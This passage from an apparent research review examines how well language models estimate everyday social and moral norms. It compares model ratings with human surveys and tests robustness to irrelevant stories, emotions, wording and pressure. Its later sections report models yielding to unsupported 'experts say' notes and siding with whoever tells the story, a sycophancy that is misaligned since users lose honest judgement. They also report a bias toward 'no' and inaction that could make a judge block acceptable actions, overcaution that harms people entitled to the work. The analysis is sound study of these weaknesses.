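These results cover only the United States. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) found that models' estimates for 48 nations were more accurate for Western societies.

### Errors that the models share

GPT-4.5 made its largest error on waving to a friend in one's own room, which it rated 3.02 and people rated 7.72. The other three models got this scenario nearly right, so the mistake seems specific to GPT-4.5. All four models made some other mistakes in common. The table lists six of GPT-4.5's ten worst scenarios, with each model's error in points.

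| | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Read in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Read in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
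| Write at a job interview | 4.94 | +2.44 | +2.51 | −3.69 | +3.06 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models misjudged mumbling in a cinema because "mumble" usually sounds negative, even though a low voice is the most considerate way to talk there. They also suspect that the models overrated kissing at the movies because books and films make it look romantic and seldom mention the people in the next row. Claude and Gemini may have interpreted reading in class as reading a novel under the desk, while people thought of a textbook. These are all guesses, since nobody asked the participants what they had in mind.

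For the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5 did worst, 24 of the other models' 30 errors were in the same direction as GPT-4.5's. Correlations between the models' errors across all 555 scenarios ranged from 0.29, for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to 0.60, for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and averaged about 0.49. A small part of that average, perhaps 0.1, probably comes from the survey and not the models. If the 40 people who rated a scenario happened to be unusually strict, every model would appear too lenient on it. The rest suggests that the models learned similar things from similar text.

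### When people estimate the average too

The comparison is not quite fair to the participants, because they gave their own opinions while the models estimated everyone's. A participant who rates reading in church 9 because she does it every Sunday has answered the question correctly, but the comparison counts her answer as an error of more than two points. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison but acknowledge that a fairer test would give people and models the same task.

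*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, a 2026 preprint, compares how well 320 people and six language models estimated the average ratings for the same 555 scenarios. The models still clearly did better than the average person, so an unequal task doesn't fully explain their advantage. This is a weaker result than beating every participant, because some people may be as good as the models.

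People often gave extreme estimates, treating a behaviour as simply right or wrong, even though they were asked to estimate a population average. But their errors differed from person to person, so averaging their estimates greatly improved accuracy. For example, if 70% of people answer 9 and 30% answer 0, no single answer is a sensible estimate of a divided opinion, but the average is 6.3.

Errors were similar across runs of one model and even across different models, so averaging the models' judgements helped very little. The most accurate estimates came from combining people's judgements with those of models.

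### Why adding people helps

Averaging the models' estimates cancels errors only if some estimates are too high and others too low. All four models in the table rated mumbling at the movies too low, so their average is still 2.63 points too low. For writing at a job interview, three models were too high and Claude Sonnet 4 was too low, so averaging reduces the error to 1.08 points.

Suppose that each member of a group has a typical error of *s* (the square root of the average squared error), that the errors of any two members have a correlation of *r*, and that nobody is consistently too high or too low. The average of *n* members' estimates then has a typical error of

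s × √(r + (1 − r) / n)

Take models with a typical error of 1 point and a correlation of 0.5, which is close to what Strimling and colleagues found. Take people who are twice as inaccurate but whose errors are unrelated to each other's and to the models'. (The figures for people are invented.)

| | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One model | 1.00 |
| Six models | 0.76 |
| Any number of models, at best | 0.71 |
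| One person | 2.00 |
| Nine people | 0.67 |
| Six models and nine people, with half the weight each | 0.51 |

Adding more models cannot bring the error below 0.71, because all the models share that part of the error. Running one model repeatedly helps even less, since *r* is then close to 1. Nine mediocre human judges do better than six good models, and the two groups together do better than either alone. Real people share some errors too, so adding more of them would eventually stop helping.

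*Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) reports much the same pattern. Groups of models soon stopped improving as they grew, groups of people kept improving, and mixed groups eventually did best. When the researchers added models in order of their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy rose at first and then fell as they reached weaker and redundant ones.

Weighting human and machine judgements equally is not always best. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) examines teams that predict the results of neuroscience studies, in which the people are less accurate on average than the language model they work with. One condition for people to improve such a team is that confidence is calibrated, so that whoever is surer is more likely to be right.

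A normative prior should be available before anybody has labelled the task, so asking nine people about every action an agent might take would defeat much of its purpose. Asking them about a few hundred common or risky actions might be feasible, and would at least correct the errors that all models make on those actions.

### Disputes on Reddit

Real conflicts take longer to describe than an action like belching on a bus. On Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum, people describe a quarrel they were in and ask who was at fault. Readers can blame the person who posted, the other party, both or neither, or say they need more information. The verdict in the comment with the most net votes becomes the forum's verdict.

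Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave 10,826 of these disputes to seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Haiku. They chose posts from October 2022 to March 2023 because, as far as they could tell, none of these were in the models' training data. Each model usually judged each dispute three times, choosing one of the forum's five verdicts and explaining it in a paragraph.

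Seven language models gave four different verdicts on one dispute posted on Reddit. An 18-year-old with social anxiety had asked her sister to go into a shop and buy her emergency contraception, which a member of staff had to unlock. The sister refused and told her to do it herself. The top comment on Reddit blamed the sister who refused, as did GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 blamed the one who had asked, Gemma blamed both, and GPT-4 and Mistral blamed neither.

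This kind of disagreement appeared throughout the study. Each model was fairly consistent with itself, but the models agreed little with each other. The combined verdict of all seven came close to the Redditors' consensus. The formula above accounts for this result, which seems to contradict the finding that models share their errors. If different models make different mistakes, *r* is low and combining their verdicts helps.

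Several things could explain why *r* was lower here. The models were older, and three were small, with about 7 billion parameters. They judged long stories with many details that could support different verdicts. They also had to say who was at fault, not estimate what other people would say, so differences in how companies train their models could have affected their answers more. It would be worth repeating the study with current models to see whether they still disagree this much.

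Every post also tells the story from one side. A model that tends to agree with whoever is asking (*sycophancy*) would too often excuse the person who posted. Four of the seven models found no fault with the sister who refused, although the top comment blamed her. One case isn't enough to show a tendency, and a model might also excuse her because its judgements favour independence. A better test would tell the same story from the other sister's side and check whether the verdict changes to favour her.

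The top comment on a Reddit thread, which serves as the reference answer, is not a representative survey, because readers choose which threads to open and can see how others have voted. Each dispute also gets a single official verdict, whether readers split almost evenly or all agreed.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, looked more closely at cases that divide people. They gave models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 choices from three earlier experiments with human participants. In each choice, two patients need the same kidney, and the respondent chooses between them based on a few facts, such as age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Society has no settled norm for most of these choices, so the tests measure how a model weighs competing considerations more than whether it knows a rule.

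On 14 of these choices, 17.3% of people's answers favoured the less popular patient. The researchers ran each model through the same choices 60 times, and the models' figures ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly agreed with the majority of people, favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They agreed less reliably when the patients differed in how many dependents they had. Claude 3.5 Haiku consistently preferred the patient with fewer dependents, whereas most people preferred the one with more.

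The differences grew when a model had to weigh one consideration against another. People usually give age more weight than drinking, but some would still choose a 70-year-old patient over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of the other facts, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. These models treated one fact as decisive and used the others only to break ties.

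In another set of choices, the researchers compared clear cases, in which over 90% of people usually agreed, with cases that other researchers had designed to be controversial. The models' choices closely matched people's on the clear cases, but on several controversial ones, most models preferred the patient whom most people had turned down. A test that uses only consensus labels, like the ones for *Plotto* and the science-fiction summaries, would have missed this disagreement.

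The researchers then let the models flip a coin instead of choosing between the patients. People used this option fairly often across all the scenarios, but the models almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

It isn't obvious that a model should hesitate as often as people do. In Fetzer's *Who gets the kidney?* (2026), a Penn State news article about the study, Hosseini suggests that people may flip a coin because they don't want to be responsible for the decision. That doesn't mean they think the patients have equal claims. A model that gives a firm recommendation when the public is split is a more serious problem, because the reader can't tell the case from an easy one.

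Further training partly fixed the problem. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 choices by 132 people and tested them on new choices by the same people. Qwen 3 14B improved the most, from 58% to 77% correct when it had to choose a patient, and from 45% to 66% when it could also flip a coin. But a decision tree, a much simpler program trained only on these data, reached 78% and 64%. The fine-tuned model had therefore learned roughly how people weigh three facts, which doesn't require a language model.

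After fine-tuning, the models did flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person had flipped. These error rates may be high because one person's hesitation over one pair of patients is hard to predict. If a person and a model each flipped a coin in a fifth of cases, independently and at random, 80% of the model's flips would come where the person had made a choice, and the model would miss 80% of the person's flips.

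### Asking directly how much people disagree

A model that gives the same answer 60 times may still be able to report that people disagree. Sixty answers from one person would probably be much alike too. Dickerson and colleagues defend their comparison by arguing that users will query a single model repeatedly, so the spread of its answers matters in practice. This is reasonable, but it applies to a model asked to choose an answer, and a model asked to describe public opinion might reflect the disagreement better.

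*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of using a language model to describe people's judgements. It uses 144 moral scenarios, which 727 Americans had rated from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral), and 38 questions about family values from a survey of 32 countries. One method was to ask a model the same question many times and treat its answers as if they came from different people. In the others, the model estimated the spread of human answers, either as a standard deviation or as the proportion of people who would pick each option.

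Asking a model to estimate the spread of people's answers reproduced that spread better than repeatedly asking it for a single verdict. The models could also predict fairly well which scenarios people would disagree about. So other studies found too little disagreement in models' answers at least partly because they asked for one verdict at a time and relied on random variation between answers to represent differences between people.

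However, the models' confidence in a rating was a poor indicator of how close it was to people's average. This makes it hard to build the confidence-weighted teams described earlier, or to have an agent ask for human help whenever its judge is unsure. A predicted split in public opinion may be a better reason to ask for help than the model's low stated confidence.

An earlier study, *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025), used a similar question but is harder to interpret. It took 400 rules of thumb from Social Chemistry 101. For each rule, 50 annotators had estimated what share of people would probably agree with it, choosing from five options that ranged from under 1% to over 90%. Eleven models answered the same question, and the researchers counted how many steps each answer was from the annotators' most common one.

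Most models were off by between half a step and one step on average, but the error depended heavily on the prompt format. With one format, Llama 3.1 8B was off by about 2.5 steps. The models agreed with each other slightly more than the annotators did. They scored between 0.11 and 0.16 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while the annotators scored −0.03.

Galarnyk and colleagues take this as a sign that models may under-represent minority views. But the numbers are low for both groups, and the annotators' score weakens the whole comparison. If 50 people agree no better than chance about how widely others accept a rule, their most common answer is an unreliable standard for judging models. That answer is also the annotators' guess about public opinion, so a model could estimate the true level of support perfectly and still lose points.

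### Expecting punishment

A norm also has consequences for people who break it. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, tested whether models can predict them. Their dataset, NormReact, has 450 short descriptions of people breaking norms, such as wearing a friend's underwear. For each one, 871 American and other online participants between them judged how the person responsible and those who found out would feel, and what the latter would do. The options included doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the person, telling an authority and keeping away. The researchers also asked what people *should* do, which follows Bicchieri's distinction between empirical and normative expectations. (She is one of the paper's co-authors.)

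The participants' answers depended strongly on how well the two people knew each other.

| | Close friends and family | Coworkers and acquaintances | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 22% | 38% | 60% |
| Confront the person | 35% | 12.5% | 8% |

Participants expected strangers to feel more anger, contempt and disgust than close friends would, but to act on these feelings less, presumably because it isn't a stranger's place to interfere.

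All six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, expected more punishment than people did, and they were less accurate for more distant relationships. The smaller open models overestimated gossip among coworkers and acquaintances by up to 66%. When Rai and colleagues asked what people should do, the models moved from gossip towards confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. However, the three commercial models and one open model shifted towards doing nothing when the observer was a stranger.

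The models seem to assume too readily that somebody will do something about behaviour they judge to be wrong. Harsher judgements of the behaviour don't explain this, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro judged how wrong and inappropriate it was about as people did, and Claude Opus 4.5 was more lenient. An agent that uses such a model to decide how to respond to other people's misconduct could annoy them by intervening too often, even if it judged accurately what counts as misconduct.

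Rai and colleagues conclude that models give a distorted picture of how people enforce norms in real life. Their data support a narrower claim, because participants said what they expected people to do and nobody observed actual behaviour. Participants may overestimate how restrained people are. Also, only a handful of people rated each description, which is enough to estimate overall percentages but not to judge any one case reliably.

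### What the law calls reasonable

Courts often need to decide whether somebody behaved *reasonably*, for example whether a shop took too long to clean up a spill when no rule sets a time limit. The judgement combines what people usually do with what they ought to do, so it lies somewhere between typical and normative.

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 25 questions with numerical answers, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half of the 500 participants gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the rest gave the amount they considered ideal. The researchers also asked 26 models for the reasonable amount, 20 times each. People and models had the same task, unlike in the study by Strimling and colleagues.

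The models' answers usually fell within the range of people's. On 23 of the 25 questions, the two sets of answers differed by more than chance would explain, but most of the differences were moderate. On four questions, the difference was so large that a randomly chosen model answer would be higher, or lower, than a randomly chosen human answer at least 80% of the time.

The models also tended to agree with each other more than people did. The researchers report the spread of answers for 22 questions, and the models' answers were less spread out than people's on 13, equally spread out on four and more spread out on five. For the landlord's notice, nearly all the models gave 24 hours. Their agreement is better evidence of uniformity than repeated answers from one model, since the 26 models came from six companies.

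Patel and colleagues think that the models may favour governments and companies. The table gives some of their examples.

| | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before deportation | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |
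| Ban on working for a former employer's competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

The answers to two other questions show the opposite pattern. People would let a city charge more for a demonstration permit than the models would, and tended to accept more data breaches at a technology company. The researchers did not design the questions to detect favouritism and call the finding preliminary.

Alternatively, the models may have been recalling the law or common practice. Several American states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice, and American immigration law generally allows 90 days to deport someone after a final order. If so, the models answered a slightly different question from the one people answered, and they would look biased wherever existing law favours governments or employers more than the public does. Patel and colleagues doubt that the answers exist in the models' training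 text, but the answers to these two questions seem quite likely to be there.

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that models depart from legal doctrine in the same way as ordinary people. When judging whether someone had been careless, the models gave more weight to what others normally do than to costs and benefits. Like consumers, they also judged hidden fees in a contract to be more enforceable than fair. Because the models were judging described cases rather than giving a number, a memorised figure would have helped them less. They were better at identifying which facts matter to people than at judging how much each one matters, and they had the same weakness in the kidney cases.

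### Model size and the Moral Machine

Larger models come closer to people's choices in at least one kind of dilemma. The Moral Machine is an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave such dilemmas to 75 versions of language models with 270 million to about 1 trillion parameters. He measured how strongly nine factors, such as age and the number of people at risk, influenced each model's choices, and calculated the distance between these influences and the average influences on people's choices.

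This distance was roughly proportional to the model's size raised to the power of −0.10. A model ten times larger is therefore about 21% closer to people, and halving the distance would require a model about 1,000 times larger. Size explained only half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, particularly the small ones.

Hardly anyone will have to make such a choice, so the result is little evidence of whether a model can judge everyday behaviour, such as how people should act on a bus. The comparison also measures agreement with a worldwide average, which a model could match while being wrong about every country.

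## Tests that change the wording, the context or the pressure

Most of the survey comparisons put each question to a model in only one form. A model could do well on them and still give a different verdict if somebody reworded the question, put an irrelevant story in front of it or claimed that experts disagreed. Researchers test for this by changing one thing and asking the question again.

Some experiments keep the action the same and change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options, so any change in the verdict is an error. Other experiments change something people care about, such as whether a lie protects a stranger or the liar's own child. A model whose verdict never changed in these experiments would be judging differently from people, but researchers can tell how much the verdict should change only by comparing human answers to both versions.

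The simplest measure is to count reversed verdicts, but the count depends on each verdict's initial probability. A rise in the probability of "wrong" from 0.45 to 0.55 reverses the verdict, while a larger fall from 0.95 to 0.60 does not. Many studies therefore report the average change in a probability or rating, although changes in opposite directions cancel out.

### An unrelated story before the question

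Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, took their idea from psychology experiments in which people were more helpful after smelling cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. They collected 30 short texts and 30 images, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. In one pleasant text, you make breakfast on a Saturday morning. In a neutral one, you brush out a stiff hairdo after a party, and in an unpleasant one, a foul-smelling drunk grabs your sleeve outside a train station. They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, because grief might excuse somebody from their usual duties.

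They put each text in front of 500 questions from the Norm Bank, the collection of judgements that Delphi learned from. The questions had the form "Is … wrong?", and the model had to say whether the action was good, acceptable or wrong. The texts were about 16 times as long as the questions. The table gives the average probability of "It's wrong".

| | No text | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
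| Qwen3-4B | 12% | 16% | 17% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33% | 36% | 35% | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78% | 75% | 79% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 32% | 35% | 33% |

Putting an unpleasant text before the question raised Qwen's probability of "It's wrong" by 21 points, nearly tripling it. A neutral text raised it by only five points, so most of the rise comes from the unpleasantness. GPT-4.1's probability changed by only four points, and neutral texts changed it more than unpleasant ones did. Its verdicts seem to respond slightly to the presence of a story before the question, but not to how unpleasant the story is.

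The differences between models are larger than any of these effects. With no text, the average ran from 12% for Qwen to 78% for Llama on the same 500 questions. Each question contains the word "wrong", which may have led Llama to that answer. Shaw and colleagues measured how far the verdicts moved, not how well they matched the crowd workers' labels, so the table doesn't show which model agreed most with people. When choosing a model as a normative prior, that agreement is probably worth checking before the effect of distractors.

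The researchers also asked the models what they would do in 687 situations where one option is clearly better, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. After an unpleasant text, Llama's probability of choosing the better option fell from 96% to 67%. A neutral text reduced it to 76%, so about two-thirds of the fall comes from adding any text. Qwen's probability fell from 98% to 86% after an unpleasant text but did not fall after a neutral one. For Gemma and GPT-4.1, the fall was less than two percentage points. Unpleasant images changed the probability by about one point at most.

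Shaw and colleagues report that, on 250 longer disputes from Reddit, reading unpleasant texts first made the models more disapproving. They base this on the verdict that both sides were at fault, which became up to seven percentage points more common. But the same texts made two of the models far more lenient towards the person who posted. Qwen's probability of blaming only that person fell from 49% to 12%, and Llama's fell from 47% to 29%. Qwen's fall is the largest change in the study. Neutral texts produced most of the fall in both models, and a bad mood is hard to accept as the explanation. The models' explanations contained much the same moral concerns whichever text came first, so reading them would not have revealed the change.

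The texts may not have been wholly irrelevant, because they address the reader as "you" and the prompt continues with what happens to "you" later. When Qwen reasoned before answering, it sometimes wrote about how the earlier experience might affect the person's behaviour. Predicting what a nauseated person would do is a reasonable way to continue such a story, but it isn't what a designer wants from a model that is supposed to judge the action.

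GPT-4.1 was the steadiest of the four models overall, and it is presumably by far the largest. Among the small models, size made no consistent difference. Unpleasant texts cost a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 14 points on the clear choices and the 4-billion version only two, but they cost the smaller Llama three points and the larger one 30. (The smaller Llama started at 65%, not far above guessing, so it had less to lose.)

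### Adding an emotion to the action

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added an emotion to the description of each action. They took 4,678 situations from Social Chemistry 101 on which people are likely to disagree, and had GPT-5.1 write two new versions of each. For example, one version read "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy", and the other began with "Feeling remorse". Seven models rated how acceptable each version was on a scale from 1 to 7, and four people rated a sample of 100 situations on the same scale. The table gives the average change in rating from the original.

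| | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 |

In most of the models, positive emotions raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. The four human raters gave slightly higher ratings on average with either kind of emotion. Only one of them followed the models' usual pattern, and their individual average changes for negative emotions ranged from −0.26 to +0.85. Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show the models' systematic shifts. Four people are too few to establish that for people in general, but their ratings suggest that people disagree about whether a bad feeling makes an action worse.

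An emotion also carries more information about an action than a smelly train station does. Somebody who feels remorse probably knows that they did something wrong, and "out of anger" gives a motive. Although remorse is a negative emotion, it raised all four people's ratings and the models' ratings. The prompt also told the models to consider how much the added emotions changed the action's acceptability, which practically invited them to change their ratings. The size of the shifts is therefore weak evidence that the models were making mistakes.

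A second test in the same study is more convincing. The justice part of ETHICS contains groups of four nearly identical claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. In one group, the speaker expects her boyfriend to take her to dinner, either because it is their anniversary (reasonable) or because she cheated on him (unreasonable). Saim and Jiang added the same emotion to all four claims in a group and checked whether the models then rated the unreasonable claims higher than the reasonable ones, which no emotion should cause. With a negative emotion, this happened in 20% of groups for Llama 3.1 8B and 19% for Qwen3-8B, but in only 3% for GPT-5.1 and 4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of the reversals in the last two models could be ordinary variation between answers.

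The small models' ratings also shift when the norm is clear. On situations where most people agree about the norm, the ratings of Llama 3.1 8B still rose by 1.18 with positive emotions and fell by 0.87 with negative ones. The ratings of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, both from late 2025, hardly changed. These are the newest models in any of these experiments, so there is fairly good evidence that newer models have improved on this particular weakness.

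### Answering "no" and doing nothing

People tend to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, which psychologists call *omission bias*. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested whether models share this bias. In its first study, a representative sample of 285 Americans and several models responded to 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set a person's own interests against the common good. When the best overall outcome conflicted with a moral rule, the models usually recommended doing nothing, a tendency that was weaker in people.

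Most questions ask whether to do something, so a preference for inaction is easy to confuse with a preference for the word "no". The preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* reports a second study, with 490 participants, that also asked about the same choices in reverse. The models again favoured inaction more than people did. All of them except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no" whichever way the question was worded, which people did not.

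Asking about both options can separate the bias towards "no" from omission bias. Suppose a model answers "yes" 35% of the time to "Should I report my colleague?" and 45% of the time to "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" These are the only two options, so the figures should add up to 100%. Support for reporting is 35% by the first question and 55% by the second, and the 20-point gap is the bias towards "no". Averaging the two gives 45%, and the remaining tilt towards silence is either omission bias or something about the case.

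404 Media reports that, for everyday dilemmas from Reddit, the gap between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. The model least affected by the wording was still about twice as sensitive to it as people were.

A strong bias towards answering "no" would matter a great deal in an agent that uses a language model to judge its actions. The answer "no" blocks an action if the question is "Is it acceptable to do this?" but lets it through if the question is "Is it wrong to do this?" The same model could therefore block acceptable actions or allow wrong ones, depending on how a programmer phrased the question.

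The biases seem to come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. According to PsyPost, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases, but the pretrained version did not. Neither did Centaur, a version of Llama fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Companies may reward cautious answers during this training, and "no" and "do nothing" often sound cautious. However, the comparison covers only one family of models and doesn't show which part of the training is responsible.

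Other research suggests that the bias isn't always towards "no". *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* tested 16 open models on factual questions and found that the bias varied widely between them. The order of the answers may also contribute, because a model that favours the last option would appear to favour "no" when the prompt says "yes or no".

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected the models' responses. They argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgements can't be upheld, because the way those studies presented the options distorted the results. This is a fair objection to any study that relied on one format, but it applies less to studies that averaged over several formats and both orders of the options.

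### Changes that should matter

People also change their minds for good reasons. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, started from dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has kidnapped some hostages, and killing its leader is the only way to save them. The researchers then made up to three changed versions of each dilemma:

- one that spells out the benefit of breaking the rule, such as preventing more deaths
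- one that describes the victims' suffering vividly
- one that replaces strangers with people close to the decision-maker, so that the hostages become "your family"

The options stayed the same, as did what would physically happen. For each version, the researchers measured

shift = P(breaking the rule, changed version) − P(breaking the rule, original version)

If a model chooses to kill the leader in 30% of its answers when the hostages are strangers and 42% when they are family, its shift is 12 percentage points. To keep wording from affecting the result, the researchers asked each question in three forms, with the options in both orders, and repeated each combination ten times.

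In a test of 22 models on 302 dilemmas, nearly all the models broke the rule more often than they had in the original dilemmas, mostly by 5 to 15 points. Models that had rarely broken rules in the originals shifted about as far as the others.

The researchers acknowledge that they did not test irrelevant changes for comparison. But Shaw and colleagues added neutral stories to dilemmas from the same source, and these shifted the judgements of four other models by one to four points. Adding any text at all may therefore have caused some of the smaller shifts the researchers found, but probably not the larger ones.

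Sauter and Schirmer gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people to test whether the models' judgements shift in the same way as people's. People also became more willing to break the rule, by 12.2 points when the victims were close to them, 10.5 when the suffering was vivid and 8.3 when the benefits were explicit. Most models, however, responded most strongly to explicit benefits.

A model can agree with people about the original dilemmas and still miss how context changes their judgements. Suppose 30% of people would break a rule for strangers, as in the original dilemma, and 45% would break it for family. A model that breaks the rule 30% of the time in both cases matches people on the original but doesn't respond to the relationship. A model that breaks it 60% of the time for strangers and 75% for family disagrees with people about the original, but its rate rises by the same 15 points as theirs.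 Testing only the original dilemma would select the first model, which is the wrong one for a task in which relationships matter.

GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65% of the original dilemmas. When the dilemmas were changed, the correlation between its shifts in judgement and people's was between 0.28 and 0.50, depending on the kind of change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people on 50% of the originals, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.40. OpenHermes 2.5, a small model from 2023, agreed on only 35%, but its correlations were 0.52 for changes that made benefits explicit and 0.61 for changes that made suffering vivid.

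However, the human survey is too small for detailed comparisons. Each participant saw one version of each dilemma, so only about 33 people answered each version. The human shift on a single dilemma therefore has a standard error of up to 12 points, about as large as the average shift. If people's true shifts vary between dilemmas by a similar amount, even a model that predicted public opinion perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.7 with the measured shifts. The ranking of the three changes by their effect on people is also uncertain, because the difference between 12.2 and 8.3 points has a standard error of nearly three points.

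Newer open models, such as those from Meta and DeepSeek, shifted more than their predecessors, while newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less. It is unclear which trend is an improvement. The ideal shift is zero for irrelevant changes, but people shift by roughly ten points for these changes. A model that stops responding to them therefore becomes steadier but less like the people whose norms it is supposed to predict.

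### Claims about what others think

In a conversation, users can also tell the model what they think the answer is. The one-sided stories on Reddit raised the question of whether models side too readily with the user. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, studied a more direct kind of pressure. They put notes before questions saying that experts, or a large majority of respondents, had chosen one of the two options. The notes gave no reasons and recommended the correct answer half the time.

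The study tested nine models on 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral questions from ETHICS. It compared how often each model abandoned a correct answer after a misleading note with how often it corrected a wrong answer after a helpful one. The second rate should be higher for a sensible model. The table shows the results for the most strongly worded notes. For the moral questions, an answer counts as correct if it matches the label in ETHICS.

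| | Facts: abandoned a correct answer | Facts: corrected a wrong one | Moral: abandoned a correct answer | Moral: corrected a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6% | 21% | 13% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8% | 21% | 10% | 12% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 22% | 36% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 48% | 68% | 62% |
| Average of all nine | 32% | 40% | 37% | 37% |

On factual questions, GPT-4o followed helpful notes more than three times as often as misleading ones. On moral questions, the models followed both kinds about equally often. Kim and Flanigan divide each model's rate of corrections by its rate of abandoned answers. The average ratio is 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones. Dividing the average rates instead gives only 1.26 for factual questions, because GPT-4o's high ratio then has less influence. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't distinguish good pressure from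 bad when they make moral judgements.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the models' moral answers were no better than guesses before any pressure. On questions with two equally common answers, they matched the ETHICS labels 50.3% of the time on average, and GPT-4o matched them 48.6% of the time. In both of the cases compared, the note recommends the option that the model did not choose. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the labels, sorting them into correct and incorrect is the same as sorting them at random, so the model will switch about equally often in both groups. A ratio near 1 is therefore to be expected, whatever the models know about morality.

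GPT-4o's chance-level performance is also strange, because even RoBERTa, the much older and smaller judge in Jiminy Cricket, beat chance on the hard commonsense questions in ETHICS. Something may have gone wrong when Kim and Flanigan turned the ETHICS items into questions with two options. Their result holds on questions where at least seven of the nine models agreed, but this check doesn't address the problem, since models can agree on answers that don't match the labels.

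A note without any argument made GPT-4o mini change about two-thirds of its moral answers and GPT-4o about one in seven, which is still worrying. These rates don't depend on the labels being right, although models may change their answers more easily when a question is confusing.

Kim and Flanigan report that more capable models were no better at resisting misleading notes about moral questions. This holds across all nine models taken together, but within each family the larger models were mostly steadier. Misleading notes changed 68% of GPT-4o mini's correct answers but 13% of GPT-4o's. For Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, the figures were 68%, 38% and 10%. The exception was the smallest Llama, with 1 billion parameters, at 12%. It was barely better than chance on the factual questions, so its steadiness probably doesn't reflect good judgement.

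Whether a model should ignore such notes depends on what it is judging. When it is judging norms, a truthful report that nearly everyone approves of an action is good evidence, so it should not ignore a real survey. The models erred by relying on an unsupported claim, and an agent that reads messages from strangers will encounter many such claims.

### What makes verdicts steadier

Averaging over several wordings is the simplest remedy. It would have reduced the influence of the misjudged set of descriptions in Superhero World, for example. For yes-or-no questions, the wordings should include opposites. Ten paraphrases of "Is it acceptable?" all share the bias towards "no", but adding "Is it unacceptable?" and reversing the answer largely cancels the bias and requires only one more query.

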